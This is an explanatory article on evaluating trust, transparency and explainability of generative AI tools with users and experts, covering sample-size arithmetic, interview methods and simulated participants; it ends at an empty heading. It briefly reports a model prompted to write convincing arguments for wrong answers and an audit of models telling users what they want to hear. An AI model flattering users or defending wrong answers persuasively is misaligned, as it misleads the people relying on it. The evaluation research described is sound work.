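# Evaluating trust, transparency and explainability in generative AI tools with users and experts

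## What these evaluations try to find out

A generative AI tool is a product that uses a generative model, a machine-learning system that composes new material from patterns in its training data, to produce text, code, images or other content. The tool also includes the interface, the sources the model draws on and the instructions its developers wrote. Before releasing a tool, teams often have intended users try it on the tasks it is meant for and ask subject-matter experts to judge whether its output is right. This is qualitative evaluation, which relies on observation, interviews and expert reading of individual cases rather than on measured rates. Much of it concerns trust, transparency and explainability, terms that people use loosely but evaluators have to distinguish.

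In an imagined evaluation session, a man whose working hours have just fallen asks a city's benefits chatbot whether he can still claim help with his rent. The chatbot replies that he can, gives an income limit, explains in one sentence why he qualifies, and links to a government page. He reads the answer and says "I'd trust that" without opening the link, and the researcher writes down his remark.

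### Trust, and whether the tool deserves it

Trust is a user's willingness to depend on a tool when a mistake would have bad consequences, and the man has just expressed it. Trustworthiness is whether the tool deserves that trust, regardless of how users feel. His remark doesn't show that it does, since the income limit in the answer may be last year's. Reliance is whether he accepts, checks, changes or rejects the output. He accepted it in the session, but at home, with the rent due, he might phone the benefits office first. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output, so someone who knows the rules has to read the answer before anyone can say whether he relied on it appropriately.

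The distinction between trust and reliance comes from older research on autopilots and industrial controllers. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent will help them reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". They define reliance as behaviour, which also depends on factors such as workload, time pressure and people's confidence in their own skill. An operator can trust a controller and still lack the time to switch it on. Lee and See give examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty left a malfunctioning navigation system in control for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Lee and See therefore advise designers to aim for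 appropriate trust, not greater trust. It follows that evaluators can't treat a rise in users' trust as an improvement by itself.

Evaluations can also examine what causes trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) calls trust warranted when the tool's trustworthiness causes it. If the tool were made worse, warranted trust should fall. Suppose a man asks a city's chatbot about the income limit for a benefit, and trusts it because of the city's logo and the tidy layout. He would still trust it if it gave the wrong limit, so his trust is unwarranted even when the limit is right. Jacovi and colleagues also hold that people always trust a tool with something in particular, which they call a contract. The man may trust the chatbot to state the rules but not to keep his income private. They also argue that trust needs risk, so an experiment that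 only asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. A paid volunteer playing an invented claimant loses nothing by trusting a wrong answer, so when he says he trusts the chatbot, he is closer to guessing how he would behave as a real claimant.

Distrust can also be unwarranted. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) sets out a grid of warranted and unwarranted trust and distrust, and treats unwarranted distrust as a failure too. The grid is a simplification, as the paper acknowledges, and it doesn't account for luck. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that appropriate trust need not be warranted. For example, someone who trusts every official-looking chatbot will trust a good one appropriately, but only by luck.

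### Transparency, explainability and faithfulness

Transparency means making available what people need to know about a tool, such as its purpose, sources, limits and use of data. The link to the government page provides some transparency, as would a notice that the chatbot does not cover disability payments. The man ignored the link. In an experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 189 of 308 participants likewise never opened a source in any of the four tasks that offered them. An evaluator has to find out both whether the information is there and whether anyone uses it.

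Explainability is the extent to which people can get an understandable account of why the tool produced an output. "You qualify because your income is below the limit" looks like such an account. Faithfulness is whether an explanation reflects what produced the output, but the sentence does not guarantee this. Kim and colleagues note that explanations of this sort describe why an answer is correct, not necessarily why the model gave it. The man may find the sentence clear, and a benefits lawyer may find it sound, but neither would learn from it whether the model compared his income with the limit.

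### Why generative tools are harder to test

The methods used to test an ordinary benefits calculator or a classifier don't work well for the chatbot. The calculator takes an income and a household size and returns a figure, so testers can work out the right figure for the cases that matter and compare. A classifier, such as one that sorts claims into complete and incomplete, makes mistakes, but it has a fixed list of possible outputs, so testers can count how often it picks the wrong one.

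Users can type anything. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe that developers often make these systems open-ended on purpose, which leaves evaluators without a precise target to measure. For example, the man might mention in passing that his sister has moved in, which could change his entitlement but isn't on any prepared list of questions.

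The answers also vary between runs. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, attribute this to the way a language model predicts one word after another, with a little random variation at each step. Two participants who ask the same question may therefore be judging different answers, and a developer who repeats a question that got a bad answer may not see that answer again.

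A wrong answer from a language model usually reads as fluently as a right one. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants could not tell AI answers to medical questions from doctors' answers, and they rated even the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'.

Finally, the same model writes both the answer and the explanation, so a wrong answer can come with an argument supporting it. For their experiment, Kim and colleagues prompted a model to argue for wrong answers. One explanation said that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. A reader who divides the two numbers will catch the mistake, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction of any kind.

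### What users can judge and what experts can judge

Users know things about their own circumstances that are hard to learn from anyone else. In *COACH meets QUORUM*, Ng, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that writes lifestyle advice from the app diaries of people living with cancer or its after-effects. Nineteen users, six cancer information specialists and two developers each judged its output. A specialist would have had no reason to object when the tool recommended that one user seek help from friends and family, but the user reported that social activity was tiring and something to avoid.

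The specialists noticed problems that the users missed. In 22 of their 79 remarks, the specialists complained that the text was not in basic Dutch, whereas users said it was easy to follow. Ng and colleagues suspect that their volunteers were better educated than the patients the specialists had in mind. If so, the specialists were speaking for intended users whom the researchers had not recruited.

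Both groups gave the advice average scores of around 4 out of 5. When the developers checked a sample line by line, 21% of 66 claims about users' data did not match the diaries, and 22% of 31 pieces of advice could not be traced to the tool's medical source. Neither the scores nor the remarks of users and experts pointed to errors on that scale. The experts could not check the claims about users' data because privacy rules kept the diaries from them. Much of the untraceable advice was also innocuous, such as naming nuts and yoghurt as examples of protein-rich food. Without such cases, the untraceable share fell to 11%, and the developers found nothing harmful. The users, however, were reading about their own lives and still rated the advice highly despite the errors about their data.

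Experts and lay users also have different ideas of what a good answer is. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked both groups to write criteria for judging a model's output in nutrition and mathematics teaching. Experts wrote criteria about facts, aiming to prevent misconceptions that would cause trouble later. Lay users cared about usability, presentation and the task at hand. Neither list would be enough alone, and the paper cites research on teaching in which experts overlooked some of what learners need.

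Experts also test these tools differently from other users. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), specialists testing a system that answers questions about scholarly papers asked questions at several levels, from basic accuracy to synthesis. One checked the paper to see whether the system had referred to the right sections. Another knew the field well enough to notice that an answer had overlooked the fact that two states are mutually exclusive. Most preferred that the system admit it didn't know rather than attempt an unreliable answer, and some worried that plausible fabrications could mislead readers, especially the general public.

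Experts, however, are not in the user's position. Jacovi and colleagues compare the expert to a teacher marking students' work, who can verify trustworthiness without being vulnerable to the result. A benefits adviser can say whether the chatbot's income limit is current, but only testing with claimants can show whether they notice that an answer assumes they live alone.

### Where qualitative evaluation sits among other tests

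*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluation into three layers: what a system can do, how people interact with it, and how it affects society. Sessions with users evaluate human interaction, while expert review of a system's answers mostly evaluates capability.

- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It is cheap to repeat and good for comparing models, but it leaves out the person reading the answer.
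- In red-teaming, testers try to provoke harmful or forbidden output. They learn what a determined person can get out of the tool, which may be far from what ordinary users meet.
- A controlled experiment assigns people or tasks to different conditions and measures the difference, so it can tie an effect to a cause.
- A field test puts the tool into real use with a limited group. The stakes and the questions are real, and the researchers control little.

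These methods work best together. Kim and colleagues began with 16 think-aloud sessions, in which participants say what they are thinking while they use the tool. The sessions suggested that explanations, inconsistencies and sources affect how much people rely on the tool. Sixteen sessions could not show how large these effects were, so the researchers used the findings to decide what to vary in an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while sources made them less likely to accept wrong ones.

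Researchers can also analyse cases qualitatively after measuring outcomes, to help explain the results. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of people using chatbots for medical decisions. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, chatbot users identified relevant conditions in about a third of cases and the right action in less than 44%, no better than a control group free to use any other resource. The researchers then read 30 of the cases and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or wrong information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading information back.

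In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) distinguished three kinds of tests for explanations. Application-grounded tests have people do real tasks with the system's help, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded tests give people, often lay people, a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from its explanation. Functionally-grounded tests involve no people and measure a stand-in for quality, such as how few factors a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such stand-ins were most appropriate once experiments with people had validated them, but researchers mostly skipped those experiments. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found 128, or 0.7%, that reported a human study. Their keyword search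 may have missed some, but hardly enough to make such studies common.

### Transparency for whom

Developers cannot rely on their own judgment to decide what counts as transparent. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers, and then held a focus group with 20 end-users. All three groups wanted much the same from these tools, above all accuracy and privacy. But only 28% of end-users said that current transparency practice reflects their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers.

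The survey also asked respondents how important they found 13 features, ranging from source citations to independent audits, and whether a tool they used provided each one. With both answers on a 100-point scale, importance exceeded availability by about 35 points on average for end-users and by less than 20 for builders. Part of the reason is that much of the existing information comes in a form end-users never see. Only 32% of them knew of model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training, performance and limits, compared with 76% of builders. The share of end-users who put usage limits among their three most useful features also rose from 12% to 44% when the scenario changed from a low-stakes question to a health question.

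These figures measure what people perceived, and Smith and colleagues are careful not to present the gaps as an audit of the tools. A privacy notice may exist that a user never found. For a team planning a test, a notice that users cannot find is still a failure, and one that is hard for builders to notice. The survey is less informative about how people would use the features they ask for. End-users rated citations and sources more highly than builders or policymakers did, yet most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues were shown sources and never opened one.

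## Choosing participants and deciding how many

Asking users whether they trust a tool can produce many answers and still teach a team very little. In *Exploring the Influence of User Interface on User Trust in Generative AI* (Ahmadianmanzary and Ouhbi, 2025), nine master's students chatted with ChatGPT and three look-alike tools. The look-alikes had different avatars, and one also had a robotic font. A hidden operator supplied all three with answers from ChatGPT. The researchers discarded two sessions that went wrong. Six of the remaining seven students put ChatGPT among the most trustworthy tools, some of them because it was famous, and five put the robotic-looking tool among the least trustworthy. But when the same seven rated the statement "I find this tool trustworthy" on a five-point scale, the robotic-looking tool scored 27 points in total and the one with the friendly avatar scored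 26.

The researchers chose topics the students didn't know, such as a trip to an unfamiliar country, so that prior knowledge wouldn't affect the ratings. This left the students with little to judge by except looks and reputation, and they faced no consequences for being wrong. "Trustworthy" could mean famous, pleasant to look at or detailed, and the students gave all of these in their written reasons.

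### Questions a session can answer

A usable question includes a user, a task and something the researcher can see or hear. For the city's benefits chatbot, "do users trust it?" might become the questions below. Once the team has written them, it also knows most of what it needs for recruitment.

| Question | Whom to recruit |
|---|---|
| Before acting on an answer about their rent, do claimants check it, and where? | People who claim the benefit or are about to |
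| Do people notice when an answer assumes they live alone? | People in shared households who are new to chatbots |
| Do advisers who use the chatbot all day still read each answer to the end? | Experienced users |
| Can someone who can't see the page find the source, and tell when an answer is wrong? | Screen-reader users |
| What keeps people from using the chatbot at all? | People who prefer the phone line, or who tried the chatbot and gave up |

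These groups can't stand in for one another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against applying findings from a mostly novice sample to experts, since AI assistance may help novices a great deal and experts not at all. An adviser also can't stand in for a claimant, because the claimant has more to lose from a wrong answer.

Sceptics are probably the hardest participants to find, because people who dislike AI have little reason to accept an invitation to try it. All the students in Ahmadianmanzary and Ouhbi's study had used ChatGPT before. A team can look for sceptics where they already get help, such as the phone line or an advice centre, and pay them for their time whether or not they use the tool.

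### What six blind and low-vision users described

Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, interviewed six people who rely on screen readers and already use generative AI, including apps that describe images from a phone's camera. They recruited mainly through the National Federation of the Blind. In interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, they discussed each person's current use of AI, then several styles of explanation in two scenarios, one about identifying an object and the other about getting help with a decision.

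Some of the interviewees' comments could have come from anyone. One participant would double-check an answer about medicine but didn't care whether a can held Coke or Pepsi. But when a description was wrong, the interviewees tended to blame the lighting or distance in their own photograph. "Garbage in, garbage out," one said. Sighted participants would have been much less likely to bring up this kind of self-blame. The interviewees may often be right, but they can't look at the can to find out whether the photo or the model caused the error. A sighted tester would see the mistake and report it. An evaluation that counts complaints would therefore miss errors that blind users blame on their photos.

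The interviewees also checked answers in ways a researcher might not recognise. One scanned a tin's barcode first, then compared the result with the AI's description. Another took three or four pictures from different angles and believed the answer if it was "bottle" three times. For money or documents, one would give up on an AI that was "acting weird" and call a human volunteer. A researcher who recorded only whether people opened a source link would have missed these checks. Developers often explain an image model's output by colouring the parts of the picture that influenced it, which is useless to someone who can't see the picture. These participants wanted to ask the tool follow-up questions, and one asked for a short description first, with more on request.

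Sakib and colleagues call the self-blame pervasive, but six interviews are too few to support that. Five of the six participants were women, all six already used AI tools, and the researchers relied on participants' accounts of their habits rather than observing them. Still, the interviews give other teams a reason to ask whom users blame when the tool fails, a question that sighted testers would have been unlikely to suggest.

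### Seeing a problem at least once

The number of participants depends on what the team wants from them. If it wants to find problems in order to fix them, the arithmetic is short. Suppose a problem affects a share p of users. One participant fails to run into it with probability 1 − p. If the participants are independent of one another, all n of them fail to run into it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one does is therefore

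1 − (1 − p)^n

which is also how MeasuringU's *Sample Sizes for Usability Studies* states it. With p = 0.31 and five participants, 0.69^5 is about 0.16, so the team has an 84% chance of seeing the problem. With p = 0.01 and twelve participants, 0.99^12 is about 0.89, and the chance is only 11%.

| Share of users affected | 5 participants | 12 participants | 30 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | 99% | over 99% |
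| 10% | 41% | 72% | 96% |
| 3% | 14% | 31% | 60% |
| 1% | 5% | 11% | 26% |

The figure of 0.31 comes from *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993), which fitted this curve to eleven interface evaluations, including those of a word processor and a telephone banking service. *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (Nielsen, 2000) advised teams to test with no more than five people and, just as importantly, to run as many of these small tests as they could afford.

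The 0.31 is also an average of rates that ranged from 0.12 to 0.58 across the original evaluations, so by the formula five people would find anywhere from 47% to 99% of the problems. The lowest rate came from a suite of office programs, where 15 users found 145 problems, 76 of which affected only one user each. A chatbot that accepts any question is probably more like the office suite than like a bank's phone menu.

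Luck also affects how many problems a small test finds. In *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003), researchers tested 60 users and then drew smaller sets from them at random. Some sets of five found 99% of the problems, while others found only 55%. The worst set of ten found 80%, and the worst set of twenty found 95%.

*Why and when five test users aren't enough* criticises the formula for ignoring differences between individuals, and reports that it held for the researchers' own data only when problems were counted without regard to frequency or severity. Differences between problems can also make the formula inaccurate. Suppose half of a tool's problems affect 60% of users and the other half affect 2%. The average is still 31%, but five participants can expect to find 54% of the problems, not 84%, and nearly all of those they miss will be rare. Rare problems can still be severe. Nielsen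 and Landauer cite studies in which severe problems were easier to find than minor ones, but those were interface problems, which tend to stop the user when they are severe, and a wrong income limit doesn't stop anyone.

With a generative tool, p also tends to be small because several things have to happen together. Say one claimant in ten mentions having a lodger, and the chatbot mishandles lodgers in three runs out of ten. Then p is 0.03, and five sessions have a 14% chance of producing the mistake. Someone then has to notice it. Nielsen and Landauer make the same point about ordinary software, where the experimenter has to realise that a user has hit a problem. This is harder when the mistake is a fluent sentence about housing rules.

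Recruiting people from the groups a fault affects can raise p. If 2% of claimants use a screen reader, a random sample of twelve claimants has about a 22% chance of including at least one screen-reader user. If the source link doesn't work with screen readers at all, one screen-reader user who tries to open it will expose the fault. It therefore makes sense to set a number for each user group separately, as medical device guidance does with its minimum group size.

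### Hearing the range of views

Interviews about how people think need a different stopping rule, because nobody knows what share of users holds a view that no one has voiced yet. Researchers usually say they stop at saturation, the point at which further interviews add nothing new. Hennink and Kaiser (2022), in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, reviewed 23 articles on how soon that happens. In most of the tests, researchers took a finished study with more interviews than it needed and checked when new codes (labels for issues in a transcript) stopped appearing. Excluding a few outliers, studies reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews (12 or 13 on average) or four to eight focus groups.

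Most of those studies had narrow aims and fairly uniform participants, such as patients with one disease. One study needed 20 to 40 interviews to find themes shared across four countries. The number needed also depends on the study's goal. A newer review by Wutich, Beresford and Bernard (2024), *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis*, puts theme saturation at 9 interviews and "meaning saturation" at 24. Meaning saturation is the point at which researchers understand the different aspects of an issue, beyond just identifying it. Dividing twelve participants among new claimants, advisers, screen-reader users and sceptics leaves three in each group, and neither review gives any reason to think three is enough. Hennink and Kaiser warn against using their range as a standard sample size. They also reject formulas that calculate the number of interviews from how common a theme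 is, since researchers rarely know that beforehand and rarely draw random samples.

In *To saturate or not to saturate*, Braun and Clarke object to the concept of saturation itself, at least for the interpretive kind of analysis they developed. They argue that claiming saturation requires researchers to treat meaning as something already in the transcripts that they can finish extracting. In their view, analysts produce meaning by interpreting what people said, so a new reading is always possible.

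Braun and Clarke also argue that saturation comes early when the codes are coarse, and that it is "virtually inevitable" if the interview questions double as the themes. In interviews about the benefits chatbot, for example, the code "checks the source" might stop yielding anything new after four people, even though one of them checks because she distrusts AI and another because he distrusts the council. Braun and Clarke suspect that researchers often choose the number of participants based on time and money and call it saturation afterwards.

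The practical argument holds even for someone who rejects their view of meaning. A team that wants a list of complaints to fix can reasonably stop after two or three interviews in a row that add nothing new, a rule some of the studies in Hennink and Kaiser's review used. But if the team wants to know why claimants trust the chatbot, it shouldn't assume it understands them just because interviews have stopped producing new codes.

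Braun and Clarke consider "information power" a useful alternative, which Malterud and colleagues proposed in *Sample Size in Qualitative Interview Studies* (2016). The more relevant information a sample holds, the fewer participants a study needs. The amount of information depends on the aim of the study, how specific the participants are to that aim, whether the study builds on established theory, the quality of the dialogue, and the strategy of analysis. By this standard, the six interviews with blind and low-vision users are strong on the specificity of the participants but weaker on the aim, which was broad, ranging from identifying tins to making decisions. Information power doesn't provide a specific sample size, so a team could use it to excuse almost any sample. Writing the justification before recruiting makes that harder.

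### Putting a ceiling on the failure rate

A manager may want something else from the same sessions. Nothing went wrong in any of them, so how often could the tool be failing? If the true failure rate is p, then n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The ceiling is the highest p that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

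For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, as an upper 95% limit for samples above about 30. After 30 clean trials, meaning trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10%. For smaller samples it is better to solve the first equation exactly, which gives an upper limit of 22% after 12 clean trials. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials, or 2,995 by the exact calculation of Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. One failure in 30 trials raises the upper limit to about 15%.

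The ceiling applies only to questions like the ones in the test. Kaur shows that finding no failures on one set of prompts puts no limit on failures with another set unless something links the two. If the chatbot's developers wrote all the test questions, the ceiling applies only to the kind of questions developers write.

Small tests are better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out, and Kaur's paper gives a formula for how much better. The formula compares how well a clean run and a run with a single failure distinguish a tool that fails at some rate from one that fails half as often. It shows that with 30 trials, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean run whenever the higher rate is below about 2.3%. This difference in strength grows as failures become rarer, which matters most for severe harms.

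### Why 3,000 prompts are not 3,000 trials

The rule of three assumes independent trials, so 30 participants typing a hundred prompts each would not supply the three thousand trials needed. One person's prompts share the same household circumstances and way of phrasing things, and in a conversation each prompt responds to the last answer. Kaur counts a hundred probes from one expert as a single trial when the expert adapts each probe to the previous reply. The participant who wanted to see "bottle" three times had a milder form of the problem, because the same model processed every picture and could make the same mistake each time.

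Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of prompts per participant, and the correlation ρ measures how similar the outcomes of one participant's prompts are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always match. With 3,000 prompts, 100 per person and a ρ of only 0.1, the effective sample size (n_eff) is about 275. If no failures are observed, the upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.1% to roughly 1.1%. Kaur considers calculations that use n_eff a rough guide and recommends modelling the clustering directly for a formal report.

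Correlations of this size occur in practice. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Google's Gemini models tell users what they want to hear, collected 8,830 responses by putting the same 350 prompts to eight models under three conditions. The correlation within prompts was 0.171, which made the responses worth about 1,716 independent ones. The clustering came from repeated prompts, and scripted user tests have the same weakness. If thirty claimants all type the same question, the team has thirty reactions but has tested the chatbot on only one question.

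Since ρ is rarely known before a study, *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) advises researchers who want to generalise to new people to count people rather than observations. In its example, 600 segments of brain recordings, 20 from each person, are equivalent to only about 48 independent segments when ρ is 0.6. Researchers who have already collected repeated sessions can check whether the repetition changes their results. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), some people had taken part more than once, so the researchers repeated the main analysis with only each person's first eligible session. Participants still rated the AI's help comprehensive more often than the control condition (66.7% of sessions against 49.4%), and the main conclusions did not change.

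### Simulated participants

A language model can play any number of participants for very little money, and *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) reviews some earlier evidence in favour of the idea. In one line of work, models given a personal background reproduced the spread of answers in the matching groups of real people. In another, models reproduced classic experiments but also showed a "hyper-accuracy distortion", in which simulated people got things right that real people get wrong. This distortion would be a serious defect in a test of whether claimants notice a wrong income limit.

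Simulated users have mostly done badly in direct comparisons with people. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) used models to simulate twelve real studies of where people first click on a page to complete a task. The models clicked in misleading places and gave misleading reasons, because they followed associations between words where people follow other cues. Giving the models personas or having them reason step by step made only a superficial difference. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to work through tasks with an AI agent, with about 40 people for each combination of age group and dialect or country. It concluded that simulated users were unreliable proxies for these participants.

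Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found hints of bias and a lack of depth in the model's writing and judgements. They present this as a case study of the difficulties of such comparisons, not as a verdict on simulating participants. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may do better. The click researchers expect the faults they found to persist unless developers address them specifically, since most stem from how language models produce text.

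Better models wouldn't remove two other difficulties. A simulated claimant has no rent to pay, so it risks nothing by trusting a wrong answer. Simulated participants from one model also share its tendencies, so their responses are correlated. Under the formula for effective sample size, a single cluster with correlation ρ gives no more information than 1/ρ independent trials. If the correlation among one model's simulated participants were 0.1, three thousand of them would give about as much information as ten independent participants.

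Simulation is more useful when researchers don't treat its output as findings about people. *BlossomPsy* (2026), which built a chatbot that assesses personality, used simulated participants to stress-test the conversation and to cover personality types that would have been hard to recruit, but kept human volunteers as its main reference. A benefits team could likewise have a model send its chatbot thousands of oddly worded questions, then have someone who knows the rules read the answers. *UnexpectedParrots* uses simulation to test the study's own questions. It generates 50 simulated people from a described population and shows researchers how each one interpreted a question, so that they can reword an ambiguous one before any real participant sees it.

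## Running test sessions with intended users

The common methods for testing a tool with its users differ mainly in whether researchers watch people use it or ask them about it, and the results often differ too. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), novices made charts with ChatGPT and reported high trust in it. Eight of them seemed to trust it because the charts looked clear, even when the charts had design flaws they hadn't recognised. The researchers saw only three attempts to verify the data, which ratings alone would not have shown.

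### Watching people use the tool

In a think-aloud session, the researcher sets a task, records the screen and the participant's commentary, and mostly keeps quiet. The method can reveal what someone was looking at when they decided to accept an answer. For example, a claimant who says "I'd trust that" while testing the benefits chatbot may have been reading the income limit or may only have noticed the city's logo. Sessions are cheap because they need little more than a quiet room and a screen recorder, but reading the transcripts usually takes longer than the sessions.

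The most common problem with asking participants to talk while they work is that it changes the task. People who have to comment on an answer tend to read it more closely, so they may catch a mistake they would miss at home. The instructions can make this worse. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) had five people test an AI fact-checker and asked them to describe their thoughts, "for example if something is unclear or confusing". That instruction helps find confusing wording, but in a test of trust it prompts people to look for problems. The researchers also warned participants that they might have to explain why they did something. It is better to ask for reasons after the task, because asking during it can lead people to invent a justification and then act on it.

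Some participants also feel awkward talking in front of a stranger. *Development of a cyber risk assessment tool for Irish small business owners* (2024) raises this problem and takes its participants' extensive suggestions as a sign that they were comfortable, though nervous people can also talk a lot. Screen-reader users would have to talk over the software reading to them, so they can comment after each step instead.

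Observation at work suits people who would use the tool all day, such as benefits advisers. The researcher sits beside an adviser during an ordinary shift, notes what the adviser does with each answer and saves questions for a quiet moment. This can show whether advisers still read answers to the end when there is a queue, or ask a colleague instead of opening the source. It takes a lot of effort and time, because the employer has to agree, the researcher has to protect the clients whose cases appear on the screen, and most of the shift is uneventful. If one answer in twenty is wrong, a researcher who watches forty answers can expect to see an adviser handle only two wrong ones. The adviser may also work more carefully than usual, especially if they suspect their manager will see the notes.

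Software can record some of what participants do during a session. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people did tasks with a chatbot on their own computers while a browser extension logged their actions. The researchers treated a switch to another window as a sign that the participant was using something besides the chatbot. The log doesn't show whether participants were checking the answer or reading their email, so researchers still have to ask them why they switched.

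### Asking people about their use

In a semi-structured interview, the researcher prepares questions but can reorder them and follow up on answers. Interviews are the easiest way to learn what people believe about a tool, such as where its answers come from, and why they stopped trusting an earlier tool. Each interview takes 20 minutes to an hour, plus time for analysis.

When asked about their habits, people describe them as they remember them, or as they think they should be. *AI Lifecycle Models Need To Be Revised* (2020), an interview study in financial technology, warns that people remember the past too favourably and that those who know the recommended practice may recite it. The study therefore asked interviewees to think about one particular project. Likewise, *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) asked 16 participants to walk through a recent task in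 which they had used a language model, and to say what makes an answer feel "good enough". It is harder to answer such questions by reciting recommended practice than it is to answer a general one like "do you check what it tells you?"

A diary study follows people over time, so it can record changes that a single session would miss. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied people who turn to chatbots for emotional support at least weekly. For two weeks, participants filled in a 12-question form after each conversation of this kind, and could attach the conversation. The researchers sent reminders every two to four days and then interviewed everyone who had made at least three entries. One participant reported feeling "unseen" by the chatbot in one entry, rewrote the instructions she had given it, and reported feeling "more seen" in the next.

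The main difficulty is keeping participants going. Of 178 people who expressed interest, 61 were eligible, 32 started and 24 finished, for vouchers of £30 to £39. They wrote 92 entries, an average of just under four each, when the minimum was three. Participants also choose which conversations to report and may forget the dull ones, in which they accepted an answer without thinking. The eight who dropped out may have had a lower opinion of the chatbot than those who stayed.

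A newer risk with written entries is that participants use a chatbot to write them. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) asked people at the end of an online survey whether they had used AI to fill it in. On the crowdsourcing site MTurk, 38.8% said yes, compared with none on Prolific, a panel of research participants. A question like that, together with a record of pasted text, flagged every response the researchers suspected. Diary researchers could also ask for voice notes.

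### Groups and sketches

A focus group brings perhaps six to eight people together with a moderator for an hour or more. Members compare experiences and argue, so the method is good for learning what a community expects, for instance whether claimants think the city should say that a machine wrote the answer. It costs less per person than interviews but can be hard to schedule. It is a poor test of reliance because nobody is using the tool alone, and one confident speaker can sway the others. The psychologist Solomon Asch found in the 1950s that people would give plainly wrong answers after hearing others give them. To limit this influence, moderators can have everyone write down an answer before the discussion starts.

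In a design session, participants sketch what they would like the tool to show them and explain the sketch. People who can't say what "transparency" should mean can often point to where on a screen they would want a warning. The method takes preparation, and some participants need help with the drawing software. It produces a wish list, and people may ignore the features they drew when those features appear in a working tool.

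### What 21 US users wanted to know about privacy

Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*, combined interviews with design sessions. They recruited 21 users on Prolific for video calls of 45 to 60 minutes and paid each of them $20. The recruitment advertisement mentioned only people's experiences with generative AI. Interviewers first asked why participants had chosen a tool, then about its benefits and harms in general, and only then about security and privacy. Twenty participants then sketched two screens, one for someone deciding whether to sign up and one for someone already using the tool.

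The order of the questions let the interviewers see which concerns participants raised unprompted. Asked what had shaped their choice of tool, seven of the 21 mentioned security or privacy. Fourteen mentioned popularity, and ten of those took it as a sign that the tool protected its users. One reasoned that ChatGPT was so big that any problem he had would be everybody's problem. Users could likewise take a city's name on a chatbot as a sign that it protects them.

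Fifteen participants said they had consulted official documents, but 13 had only skimmed them and the other two had asked an AI tool for a summary. Eight doubted companies' claims about security and privacy. One pointed out that when he told ChatGPT not to remember a session, he had no way to confirm that it had complied. Ten felt uneasy about using the tools for sensitive purposes such as legal questions, and three had reduced or stopped their use of some tools.

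In the sketches, participants generally wanted a short summary before signing up and detailed controls afterwards. All 20 drew something static, such as a label, and eight added ways to ask questions or open up details. Eight also wanted to be told what a privacy switch would do before it took effect.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that asking people to sketch screens may have steered them towards solutions that fit on a screen. They also present the sketches as stated preferences, not yet tested against behaviour. The interview findings are stronger, particularly those that came before any mention of privacy. But the interviewees all used AI already, 18 of them using their favourite tool at least daily, so the interviews did not include people who had avoided these tools because of privacy concerns.

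### What builders mean by transparency

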